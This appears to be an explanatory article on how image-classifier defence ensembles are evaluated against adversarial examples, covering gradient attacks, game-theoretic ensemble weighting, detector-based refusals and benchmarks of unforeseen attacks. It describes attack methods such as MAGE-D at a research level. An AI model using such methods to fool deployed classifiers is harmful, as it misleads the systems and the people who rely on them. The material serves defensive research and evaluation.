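# Robustness of Defence Ensembles to Attacks Left Out of Tuning: What Held-Out Adversarial Accuracy Shows

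## What is measured when a defence ensemble is attacked

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier return the wrong label. A defence ensemble combines several classifiers, each hardened against such pictures in some way, in the hope that a picture altered to fool one will not fool the rest. Researchers test an ensemble by running known attacks against it and reporting the share of pictures it still labels correctly. How much that share shows depends on which pictures and attacks they used, and on whether the builders had already used them to set up the ensemble.

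### How a small change flips a label

The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each of its pixel values by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, then labelled it "gibbon" instead of "panda", though a person would notice no difference. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

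The attack changes the image in one step. For each pixel value, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The change is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the error and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If each moves by 0.031 and the average weight is 0.1, the output shifts by about 9.5.

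An attack needs a limit on how much it can change a picture, since otherwise the attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is that no pixel value may change by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8/255). *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit for its ensembles. All the versions of a picture that respect the limit make up its perturbation set. For a CIFAR-10 picture, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to 17 values, so the set can contain roughly 10^3,780 pictures. An attack can search only some of them, so if it finds none that the ensemble misclassifies, the set may still contain one.

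The limit is also somewhat artificial. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that real attackers do not restrict themselves to small changes per pixel. They defend the limit because it makes claims precise enough to refute, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

### What the attacker knows

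A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, and so can compute the gradient above directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit pictures and read the answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses both terms and puts a range of "gray-box" attackers between them. A black-box attacker can attempt a transfer attack by building or borrowing a different model, computing adversarial examples on it, and trying them on the target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

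An attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage as black-box ones. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* on Inception v3, another image network. A one-step attack computed on the network itself caused errors on 69.6% of test pictures, while attacks transferred from other networks caused errors on 43.8% at most. The order reversed for a copy that Kurakin and co-authors had hardened in an earlier paper by training it on one-step adversarial examples. The direct attack caused errors on 26.6% of pictures, and transferred attacks caused errors on 35 to 36%.

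The order had reversed because training had distorted the error surface around each picture until the gradient no longer gave the direct attack a useful direction, an effect known as gradient masking. The perturbation set still contained harmful pictures, but the direct attack had stopped finding them, so running only that attack would have given too high an accuracy.

### Combining classifiers, and tuning the combination

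The case for ensembles depends on attacks failing to transfer between members, so an ensemble of near-copies adds little robustness. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a classifier that applies a random transformation to each picture before labelling it. Two networks trained on adversarial examples each labelled more than 99% of the resulting pictures correctly. But the original classifier labelled only 18.6% correctly when the pictures came from an attack on a version of itself with ten transformations instead of one.

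Suppose three classifiers look at an altered picture of a cat. One gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 and "dog" 0.40, another gives 0.55 and 0.45, and the attack has thoroughly fooled the last, which gives 0.05 and 0.95. There are three common ways to turn this into an answer:

- Averaging adds up the probabilities and divides by three. "Dog" wins by 0.60 to 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong.
- Voting counts only each classifier's top label. "Cat" wins by two to one.
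- Random choice picks one classifier and uses its answer. With equal chances, the ensemble is right two times in three.

Under averaging, one member that is confidently fooled by an attack can outweigh two less confident members, a weakness Mahmood and colleagues report in their tests. Averaging does have some theoretical support. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) proves that averaging two networks lowers the expected error compared with using one. The proof applies only to pairs of nearby pictures from different classes, and it relies on assumptions about how well the networks already perform.

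*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) formally defines random choice as having each classifier d answer with a fixed probability α_d. The draw does not depend on the picture, so the attacker cannot influence it. The ensemble's accuracy on a picture is then the total probability of the members that classify it correctly. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that the worst-case accuracy of such an ensemble is no lower than that of its worst member, because the attacker must choose a single altered picture before the draw, and that can do no more harm than a separate picture made for each member. The ensemble may still do worse than its best member.

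Tuning an ensemble means choosing how much each classifier counts, without changing the classifiers themselves. Mahmood and colleagues run every attack on their list, record each defence's accuracy under each attack in a payoff matrix, and use the matrix to compute the classifier probabilities that maximize the lowest accuracy across the list. They also let small groups of classifiers vote, in which case the probabilities apply to groups. For CIFAR-10 the list had 64 attacks, and the resulting probabilities depend on those attacks and on the images used to run them.

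### Three things called "held-out"

In ordinary machine learning, held-out data are data not used in training. With defence ensembles, both images and attacks can be held out, and authors use "held-out" for tests that have little in common.

Held-out images are new images perturbed by the same attacks used in tuning. Mahmood and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial examples with each attack, filled the payoff matrix from 800 of them, and measured accuracy on the other 200. If the weights had merely fitted quirks of the 800, accuracy on the 200 would drop. This check is useful, but it does not measure accuracy against a 65th attack left out of tuning.

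A held-out attack is a new method that searches the same perturbation set. It can differ only modestly from the old ones, as when Tramèr and colleagues hardened networks with examples computed on some models and tested them with examples from "holdout" models. For a larger difference, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, studied a defence that combines predictions from several layers of one network, which receives each image at several noisy resolutions. The defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, but about 11% under an attack the team adapted to it. The perturbation limit was 8/255 both times, so the gap of about 50 points came entirely from the search. The test used only 100 images, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the sample. This is not a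 held-out test in the strict sense, because the defence had no weights fitted to a list of attacks.

Finally, an attack may leave the perturbation set by making larger changes, rotating the picture, or measuring distance in another way. Carlini and colleagues regard such results as useful but do not count them as breaking a defence, because they fall outside the robustness claimed for it. An attack can easily leave the set by accident. In an earlier version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues chained several attack stages and measured each stage's change from the output of the previous one, so the total change grew to ten times the permitted size. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results.

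### Five accuracy figures in order

Even with the pictures and attacks settled, one set of test results yields several accuracies. Take a deterministic classifier, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same picture, a fixed set of pictures, and attacks that all stay inside the perturbation set. Then:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the strongest attack per image ≤ lowest accuracy under any single attack ≤ average accuracy over attacks

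The average accuracy over a set of attacks cannot be lower than the lowest accuracy under any one of them, and the two are equal only if all the attacks are equally successful.

The lowest accuracy under any single attack applies to an attacker who uses one method on every picture. If the attacker can choose a method for each picture, a picture counts as correct only when the classifier labels it correctly after every attack on the list. This per-image accuracy cannot exceed the single-attack figure, because any picture that survives every attack also survives each one alone. If f(a(x)) is 1 when the classifier labels picture x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise, the per-image figure is the mean over x of the minimum over a of f(a(x)), while the single-attack figure is the minimum over a of the mean over x.

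Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image figure, but note that the single worst attack often comes very close to it in practice. For ensembles, the gap seems to be larger. Mahmood and colleagues score defences by the mean of clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, their best equal-weight ensemble scored 77.25% when the attacker had to use one attack for all images, and the best scored 57.55% when the attacker could choose a different attack for each image. This is roughly what one would expect, since if the members have different weak spots, different attacks will fool the ensemble on different images.

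Worst-case accuracy counts a picture as correct only if nothing in its perturbation set changes the label to a wrong one. The listed attacks have tried a few members of that set, so a picture that survives everything survives them, but not the other way round. Every attack result is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, however many attacks went into it. (The unaltered picture belongs to the set as well, which is why worst-case accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.)

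Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy because it counts only images for which there is a proof that no permitted change causes a misclassification, and a proof method may fail on an image that is safe.

When a defence makes random choices, it has only some probability of labelling an image correctly, and an image labelled correctly in one run may be mislabelled in the next. The inequalities still hold for the true probabilities, but figures measured from a single run can violate them. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a randomised defence, they ran everything ten times. They even attacked images that the defence had mislabelled before any attack, because it might have labelled them correctly on another try.

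### Ten pictures

Suppose an ensemble labels ten pictures correctly when none are attacked. Attack A fools it on pictures 1 to 4, and attack B on pictures 4 to 7. Each attack alone lowers accuracy to 60%. An attacker who uses whichever attack works on each picture fools the ensemble on pictures 1 to 7, which lowers accuracy to 30%.

Now someone tries attack C, which fools the ensemble only on picture 8. Accuracy under C alone is 90%, but the attack shows that worst-case accuracy is at most 20%. Suppose also that a proof of robustness exists only for picture 10.

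| Measure | Attacks A and B | Attacks A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | 60% | 70% |
| Lowest under any single attack | 60% | 60% |
| Strongest attack per image | 30% | 20% |
| Worst-case accuracy | between 10% and 30% | between 10% and 20% |
| Certified accuracy | 10% | 10% |

Adding attack C raised the average by ten points, even though C only revealed another weakness. Anyone can inflate the average this way by adding weak attacks. The lowest single-attack figure did not change. It is still unknown whether any attack can succeed on picture 9, since none has so far and no proof covers it.

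Testing ten new pictures under attacks A and B would not have helped either. It might have confirmed the 60% and the 30%, but picture 8 would still have looked safe until someone thought to try C.

Researchers disagree about what a defence ensemble's accuracy under attack shows. Some hold that a good enough list of attacks supports a guarantee, because one can compute weights that keep accuracy above a known level against any attack on the list. Others leave some attacks out of tuning and use accuracy on those attacks to measure how far the defence generalises. A more sceptical group sees little evidence in results from attacks that were not designed for the defence in question. Others say that only a proof is enough, because nothing else covers the attacks nobody has tried.

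## The view that a listed set of attacks is enough for a guarantee

Researchers who tune an ensemble on a fixed list of attacks often justify this with game theory. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses classifiers, the attacker chooses how to alter the pictures, and the score is the share of altered pictures that the defender still classifies correctly. If both sides have a finite list of moves, the defender can compute a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average score, however the attacker chooses among the listed moves.

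### Why random choice can beat any single classifier

A defender who always uses the same classifier gives the attacker a fixed target. In *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) conclude that no fixed classifier is the best possible against every attack. They prove that the game between defender and attacker has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pairing of one classifier with one attack in which neither side would gain by switching.

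In rough outline, the best attack on a classifier takes pictures close to its decision boundary (the line where its answer changes) and pushes them just across. The strip along the boundary then holds pictures from the wrong class, so the defender does better by swapping the labels there. But swapping the labels moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that training on attacked pictures, known as adversarial training, can never give a perfect defence, because some other attack will always work better on the retrained classifier.

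The proof assumes that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering pictures, either fixed for each picture or growing with the size of the change. Without this penalty, the attacker loses nothing by pushing every picture towards the boundary, including those that can never cross it. This can produce a trivial equilibrium in which the defender has no useful reply.

A defender can lower the worst-case error by choosing between classifiers at random. For any classifier, there is a second one that does best against the strongest attack on the first. Pinot and colleagues prove that using the first most of the time and the second otherwise gives a lower worst-case error than using the first alone, once the attacker's penalty is included. The mixture has more weak spots, but an attack on any of them works only when the vulnerable classifier is drawn.

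In a small drawing that illustrates this, an attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but opens up four new ones, leaving seven. With an even random mix of the two classifiers, six of the old attacks and three new ones work only half the time, so the attacker succeeds on 6.5 points on average.

The experiment by Pinot and colleagues has held up less well than their theorem. On CIFAR-10, their mixture of two networks kept 55% accuracy under an attack adapted to the mixture, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* later used a stronger attack and found such mixtures less robust than single adversarially trained networks. Pinot and colleagues had warned that their method gives no certified accuracy.

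### What "no duality gap" means

Pinot and colleagues left open whether the game has an equilibrium when both sides can choose at random. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) settled the question for an attacker who faces no penalty. The paper begins with an example small enough to check by hand.

All the data lie on a line. Half the points are in class "minus", at 0. The other half are in class "plus", split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two classifiers. The left-hand one labels everything left of −½ "plus" and the rest "minus", and the right-hand one labels everything right of +½ "plus" and the rest "minus".

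With no attack, each classifier misclassifies one of the two groups of plus points, which is a quarter of the data. Under attack, each misclassifies every point, because the attacker moves the plus points to 0, where both classifiers output "minus", and moves the minus points to whichever side the classifier labels "plus".

Now suppose the defender tosses a fair coin to decide which classifier to use. The attacker can still cause every plus point to be misclassified. But the attacker has to move a minus point either left or right, and either move fools only one of the two classifiers, so the error falls from 100% to 75%.

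If the attacker always moves the minus points to the right, a defender who notices can switch to the left-hand classifier and err on only half the data. So the attacker should toss a coin as well. Once both sides do, neither can gain by changing strategy. This is a mixed Nash equilibrium, "mixed" because the players choose at random.

The duality gap is the difference between the error when the defender commits first and the error when the attacker does. In this example, if the defender has to commit first to one of the two classifiers, the attacker can respond to that choice and the error is 100%. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can respond and hold the error to 75%, so the gap is 25 percentage points. If the defender may instead commit to a coin toss between the classifiers, the error is 75% in either order and the gap is zero.

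Meunier and colleagues prove that the gap is always zero when both sides can randomise, under mild conditions on how one measures error. The lowest error a random defence can reach against an attacker who has studied it equals the highest error an attacker can force without seeing the classifier at all. In practice this means that the defender can publish the probabilities and lose nothing, as long as nobody can predict the individual draw. (Sometimes no exact best mixture exists, but the defender can get as close to the limit as desired. With a finite set of classifiers, an exact one always exists.)

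The theorem shows that a best mixture is worth looking for, and that it stays the best even if the attacker knows its probabilities. The error can still be large, and in the example it is 75%. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, had found an equilibrium in a narrower setting, between a one-step gradient attack and a defence that adds a random change of its own. Their result assumes that the decision boundary is flat near every picture.

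Finding the mixture is harder than proving that one exists. The attacker in the theorem may use any alteration within the limit, so the defender would need to know the most damaging alteration of every picture against every possible mixture. Meunier and colleagues note that this is usually NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. One of their algorithms assumes that a nearly optimal attack is available on request. When they trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, using an ordinary gradient attack for this purpose, they gained slightly more than one percentage point over a single adversarially trained network. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long.

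### Replacing the attacker with a list

Mahmood and colleagues make the game solvable by limiting each side's options. Their method, Game theoretic Mixed Experts (GaME), was published in 2022 and revised in 2023 and 2025. The defender has a handful of existing classifiers instead of every possible one, and the attacker has a list of existing attacks instead of every possible alteration. An attack here is a method together with its target, so the same method aimed at two different classifiers counts as two attacks.

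The defender first fills the payoff matrix by testing each defence on N pictures altered with each attack. The entry R(d, a) is the share of pictures altered with attack a that defence d labels correctly. If the defence is itself random, the entry is its average probability of labelling a picture correctly.

The defender then looks for a probability λ(d) for each defence, together with a number r*, that solve this problem:

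- maximise r*
- subject to Σ λ(d) · R(d, a) ≥ r* for every listed attack a, summing over the defences d
- with all the λ(d) at least zero and adding up to 1.

The sum in the middle line is the ensemble's expected accuracy under attack a. Since r* cannot exceed any of these sums, maximising r* maximises the lowest of them. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and quickly. With eight defences and 64 attacks, it has only nine unknowns and 64 inequalities, besides the conditions on the probabilities.

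The result also covers an attacker who switches between listed attacks at random, because the defence's accuracy is then an average of its accuracies against those attacks. It does not cover an attacker who picks the best listed attack for each picture. Mahmood and colleagues built a variant called Ada-GaME for that case.

In the dual of this linear program, the attacker chooses probabilities over attacks to make the best defence's accuracy as low as possible. Both programs have the same optimal value, r*. This is the finite version of having no duality gap, and unlike in the general version, one can compute the answer.

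### A game with two defences

The CIFAR-10 payoff matrix in the 2022 version has seven defences and 28 attacks, but two of each are enough to show how the method works. The first defence, RF, is a ResNet, a common type of image network. The second, VF, is a vision transformer, which has a quite different internal design. Both went through a form of adversarial training. Both attacks use APGD, which repeats the gradient step many times and adjusts the step size as it goes. APGD(RF) is aimed at RF and APGD(VF) at VF.

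Each defence does much worse against the attack aimed at it. RF keeps 50.25% accuracy under APGD(RF) and 72.5% under APGD(VF), while VF keeps 29.5% under APGD(VF) and 81% under APGD(RF).

Let p be the probability of using RF. The mixture's accuracy is then:

- under APGD(RF): 50.25p + 81(1 − p) = 81 − 30.75p
- under APGD(VF): 72.5p + 29.5(1 − p) = 29.5 + 43p

Raising p lowers accuracy under APGD(RF) and raises it under APGD(VF), so the lower of the two accuracies is highest where they are equal. Solving 81 − 30.75p = 29.5 + 43p gives p = 51.5 / 73.75 = 0.698, at which both accuracies equal r* = 59.5%.

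| | RF alone | VF alone | Half and half | 69.8% RF, 30.2% VF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD(RF) | 50.25% | 81% | 65.6% | 59.5% |
| APGD(VF) | 72.5% | 29.5% | 51% | 59.5% |
| Lower of the two | 50.25% | 29.5% | 51% | 59.5% |

The tuned mixture gains about nine points over RF, the better of the two defences. An even split gains less than one, so nearly all the benefit comes from choosing the weights well. VF helps, even though its own worst score is 29.5%, because it does well exactly where RF does badly.

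Solving for the attacker's best mixture gives the same value. If the attacker uses APGD(RF) 58.3% of the time and APGD(VF) otherwise, both defences score 59.5%, so no mixture of them can score higher.

In the full game with seven defences, the solution gives 75% of the weight to RF, 16% to a classifier that applies five random transformations to each picture, 7% to a spiking neural network (loosely based on how nerve cells fire), and 2% to VF. The other three defences get no weight, including the one with the highest clean accuracy, 98.4%. The spiking network gets its share even though one of the listed attacks cuts its accuracy to about 1%. The value of this game is 57.3%, lower than in the two-defence game because the attacker has 28 attacks to choose from instead of two.

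### How often attacks carry over from one defence to another

Mahmood and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer among nine defences. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that all nine classified correctly, attacked each defence with whichever of three methods worked best on it, and tested the altered images on the other eight. On average, the other defences misclassified the altered images 21.62% of the time.

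The rates varied widely around the average. Images made to fool the classifier with five random transformations also fooled the version with one transformation 95.7% of the time. Images made to fool VF fooled another defence built around a vision transformer 78.3% of the time. Defences with different designs usually shared fewer weaknesses, but there were exceptions. For example, attacks on VF fooled the classifiers with random transformations 44% to 48% of the time, although those classifiers use a different type of network.

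Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Attacks on the classifier with one random transformation fooled that other transformer-based defence 4.1% of the time, while attacks on that defence fooled the classifier 39.6% of the time. Counting the different designs in an ensemble is therefore not enough, and the payoff matrix is useful partly because it records how well each attack works against each defence.

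The 21.62% comes from attacks that each had a single target. An attacker who knows about the ensemble can target several members at once, and Mahmood and colleagues included such attacks in their list. Later versions of the paper call the basic method MAGE. It uses a weighted combination of two defences' gradients to search for one alteration that fools both.

MAGE takes a lot of computation with three or more targets and, according to the paper, "does not scale well" beyond two. In a test against three undefended networks together, their combined vote still classified 54.6% of the pictures correctly. The list therefore contains attacks on single defences and on pairs, but none on larger groups, although the ensemble may use them.

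### Letting groups vote, and letting them refuse

The same linear program can handle groups of classifiers that vote. Each group becomes another row of the payoff matrix and gets a probability like any other defence. Eight classifiers can form 255 groups, counting single classifiers as groups of one.

The extra rows take little computing time, because the defender can store each classifier's answer to each altered picture and work out the votes afterwards. In the 2022 experiment, running the seven defences on all 22,400 altered pictures took 2.9 hours on a desktop computer, including about five minutes to evaluate the groups and solve the program. The 2.9 hours doesn't include making the altered pictures.

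Voting raised r* from 57.2% to 62.3% and clean accuracy from 85.8% to 96.2% when each member cast one vote and groups could have up to five members. An attacker who fools one or two members of a larger group may still fail because the other members can outvote them. Voting can also correct individual members' mistakes on unaltered pictures.

In the 2023 version, Mahmood and colleagues added a detector. The group votes as before, but if two or more labels tie for the most votes, the ensemble outputs "adversarial" instead of a class. An attack now succeeds only if the ensemble gives a wrong label, so the attacker has to get enough members to make the same mistake, which is much harder than getting them to make different ones. With a group of two, any disagreement results in the "adversarial" output.

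An ensemble that refused every picture by answering "adversarial" would have perfect accuracy under attack but be useless. To prevent this, Mahmood and colleagues add one more "attack" to the list, one that leaves the picture unchanged. Accuracy on unaltered pictures then becomes one of the scores that r* cannot exceed, so the program cannot achieve robustness through unlimited refusals.

It can still improve robustness a good deal. In that version, the best CIFAR-10 ensemble without a detector had 63% accuracy under attack and 96.2% on clean pictures. With the detector, the figures were 82.31% and 82.9%. These last two are nearly equal, as one would expect if the program had kept giving up clean accuracy for robustness until the clean pictures became the binding constraint.

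The paper also introduces MAGE-D, an attack designed against the detector. It begins with an ordinary MAGE attack. If that fails, it takes a wrong label that one member already gave and pushes the other members towards it. For a detector made of two undefended networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.4% under MAGE and 10.4% under MAGE-D. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, it was 85.3% under MAGE and zero under MAGE-D. Later lists include MAGE-D, so it affects the tuned weights.

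### The 2025 experiment

The largest test is in the 2025 version, in which Mahmood and colleagues used eight defences on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. They attacked each defence with the single-target method that suited it, and each pair of defences with both MAGE and MAGE-D. This gives 64 attacks on CIFAR-10 (8 on single defences and two on each of 28 pairs) and 25 on Tiny ImageNet (5 on single defences and two on each of 10 pairs).

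By their account, the resulting ensemble was 18 percentage points more robust than the best single defence on CIFAR-10 and 27 points more robust on Tiny ImageNet. On both datasets, that defence was a Wide ResNet that another team had adversarially trained with extra AI-generated images.

These gains depend heavily on the detector. The 18-point gain is for the version that may answer "adversarial", while the single network has to name a class every time. Whether a refusal should count as a success depends on the use. A service that checks uploaded photographs can send doubtful ones to a person, but a car approaching a junction still has to decide what to do.

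The ensemble's gain also depends on which single defences it is compared with. In 2023, before the Wide ResNet joined the comparison, the best single defence on CIFAR-10 kept 45% accuracy under attack, and the reported gain was 37.3 points. In 2025 the best single defence kept 70%. The ensemble also improved, from about 82% to 88%, but its lead fell by about half because a single well-trained network did much better than the earlier single defences.

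The paper's W-Robust score, the average of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, rose on CIFAR-10 from 83.15% for the best single defence to 88.55% for the ensemble with the detector. The ensemble's clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower. These figures imply that the single defence scored 96.3% on clean images and 70% under attack, while the ensemble scored 89.1% and 88%.

On Tiny ImageNet, W-Robust rose from 47.25% to 56.60%. The 27-point gain in robustness probably belongs to the same ensemble, in which case clean accuracy must have fallen by about eight points. Without the detector, the best ensemble in which each member cast one vote scored 49.30%, only about two points above the single network. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from the detector, which allowed the ensemble to refuse inputs.

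A plain average weights clean accuracy and robustness equally, which amounts to assuming that half of all pictures are under attack. Few systems are attacked that often. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the ensemble makes fewer errors overall only if attackers have altered more than about 29% of the pictures, since 7.2 / (7.2 + 18) = 0.286. Below that share, the single network does better unless errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones. They often do, but then the right weights depend on how much harm each kind of error does, and equal weights would be right only by coincidence.

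The earlier Tiny ImageNet results should be read with caution. In the 2022 version, Mahmood and colleagues reported an r* of 36.9% for an ensemble that draws one defence at a time, but their printed weights and payoff matrix give about 25.2%. The 2022 CIFAR-10 weights do reproduce the stated 57.3%. In 2023, with a longer list of attacks, they reported 22.4% on Tiny ImageNet for the same kind of ensemble, and their figure for the best ensemble without a detector fell from 44.5% to 24.5%.

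### Held-out pictures, listed attacks

Each experiment holds out 200 pictures per attack to check that the weights have not merely fitted the 800 used for tuning. In 2022, Mahmood and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 mixture of single defences on the held-out pictures from all 28 attacks. The lowest accuracy was 57%, close to the 57.3% minimum calculated by the program. They also varied the number of pictures used for tuning and usually found only a small difference between r* and the measured accuracy.

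All of those pictures came from attacks on the list. The abstract of the 2023 version says that the paper's new attacks are used to verify robustness against "unforeseen attacks", but the experiments do not test that, because the new attacks have their own rows in the payoff matrices the program used to compute the weights.

The theorem of Meunier and colleagues does not turn r* into a guarantee either, because it concerns an attacker who may use any alteration within the limit, while r* concerns one who may use only 64 methods. Like any accuracy under known attacks, r* is only an upper bound (apart from sampling error) on the mixture's worst-case accuracy, and the theorem does not indicate how far below r* that accuracy lies.

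Someone who holds the game-theoretic view can accept all of this and still defend the method. When a new attack appears, the defender can add it to the matrix and solve the program again without retraining any network. Mahmood and colleagues present this flexibility as one of the framework's main advantages. They also point out that running many nearly identical attacks adds little to an evaluation, so a fairly short list may replace a much longer one.

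Whether that is good enough depends on how different the next attack is from those already listed and how much harm it does before someone adds it to the list. The experiments measure neither, because they tested the ensemble only on attacks in the matrix.

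## The view that left-out attacks measure how far a defence generalises

Image classifiers are normally tested on pictures they were not trained on, because they may have memorised the training pictures. Some researchers think a defence should likewise be judged only on attacks that its makers did not use, since attackers change their methods once they know what a defence catches. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

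The two defences from Mahmood and colleagues' payoff matrix show how far accuracy can fall under a left-out attack. If the list had contained only APGD(RF), the attack aimed at the ResNet, the linear program would have given all the weight to the vision transformer and reported an r* of 81%. Under the left-out APGD(VF), that ensemble's accuracy is 29.5%.

### A benchmark of unfamiliar attacks

OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (August 2019) announced an early benchmark of this kind, a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR). To compute it for one attack, the tester adds up a model's accuracy at six attack strengths, divides by the same total for a network trained on that attack, and multiplies by 100. A model that scores close to 100 does about as well as the network trained on the attack, despite not having been trained on it. On CIFAR-10, the team chose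 the strengths by doubling the limit until even the attack-trained network's accuracy fell below 40%.

The usual limit on an attack, called L∞, caps how far each pixel value may move. An L2 limit instead caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, so the attacker may change a few pixels a lot. In the 2019 experiments, training a network on larger L∞ changes kept raising its score against L∞ attacks, but beyond a certain size its average score against six other kinds of attack fell, which tests with L∞ attacks alone would not have shown.

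Kaufmann and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark around 19 attacks, 18 of them new. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that alters a picture x according to some adjustable numbers δ. The "wood" attack, for example, overlays rings like those in a plank, and δ controls their shape. Other attacks add snowflakes, warp the picture, or pixelate parts of it. A limit on the size of δ defines the perturbation set, which the attacker searches by repeated gradient steps. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per picture left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%.

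The score, called UA2, is the unweighted average of a model's accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. Defenders may not train on these eight, but they may use the other 11 to tune their settings, much as they would use a validation set. They must also let the attacker compute gradients.

The models ranged from ordinary and adversarially trained ResNets to large recent networks with no adversarial training. The table gives a selection, with an L∞ limit of 4/255.

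| Model, tested on ImageNet | Clean accuracy | Under L∞ attack | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base, trained on L∞ attacks | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

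Which of the two adversarially trained ResNets is more robust depends on the test. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern network, misclassifies every image under the L∞ attack but does better than both ResNets on the unfamiliar attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are correlated but distinct, and they recommend L2 training as the baseline.

All of these scores are low, and the average hides large differences. The ResNet trained on L2 attacks kept 39.7% accuracy under an attack that works through JPEG compression but 0.3% under one that overlays coloured polygons, so an attacker free to choose would use the polygons.

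### When robustness should carry over

A benchmark can show that robustness failed to carry over without explaining when it should. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) sets out a theory to explain this. For each picture x, the source threat model S gives the set S(x) of altered versions that the defender trains against, and the target threat model T gives the set T(x) that the attacker can use. The paper calls the attacker unforeseen only if T strictly contains S. If S contains T, good results on S also apply to T.

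Let L_S(f) be the average, over all pictures, of the highest loss that classifier f suffers anywhere in S(x), where loss is a number that grows with the classifier's error. Let L̂_S(f) be the same average over the training sample only. The generalisation gap then splits into two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

Testing on held-out images measures only the right-hand bracket, which is the drop in accuracy from moving to new images with the same attacker. The left-hand bracket is the drop from facing a stronger attacker.

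To bound the left-hand bracket, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a top layer g, which turns those numbers into a label. They define the variation of h over T as

V(h, T) = average over x of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, with x₁ and x₂ both in T(x).

In words, variation is how far apart the attacker can push the features of two permitted versions of the same picture. The bound is

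L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where σ limits how fast the output of g can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output.

To prove the bound, let x₁ be the most damaging version of a picture in T(x) and x₂ the most damaging in S(x). Since T(x) contains S(x), it contains both, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the definition. The outputs then differ by at most σ times that maximum, and the losses by at most ρσ times that maximum. Averaging over pictures gives the bound.

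A defender who doesn't know T can't compute V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore look for an expansion function s, increasing from s(0) = 0, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the defender might end up with. If one exists, lowering the variation on the known attacks also lowers the bound for the unknown ones. For a linear extractor, if T has twice the L∞ limit of S, the variation doubles, so s(v) = 2v. But if S contains only the unaltered picture, V(h, S) is zero for every extractor while V(h, T) can be anything, so in general no expansion function exists.

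Whether one exists for a real network is an open question. Dai and colleagues prove it for linear extractors under some conditions, where S is an L∞, L2 or similar limit and T adds another. For ResNet-18, they measured 315 saved networks for each source attack and found that a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. They also warn that the bound can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

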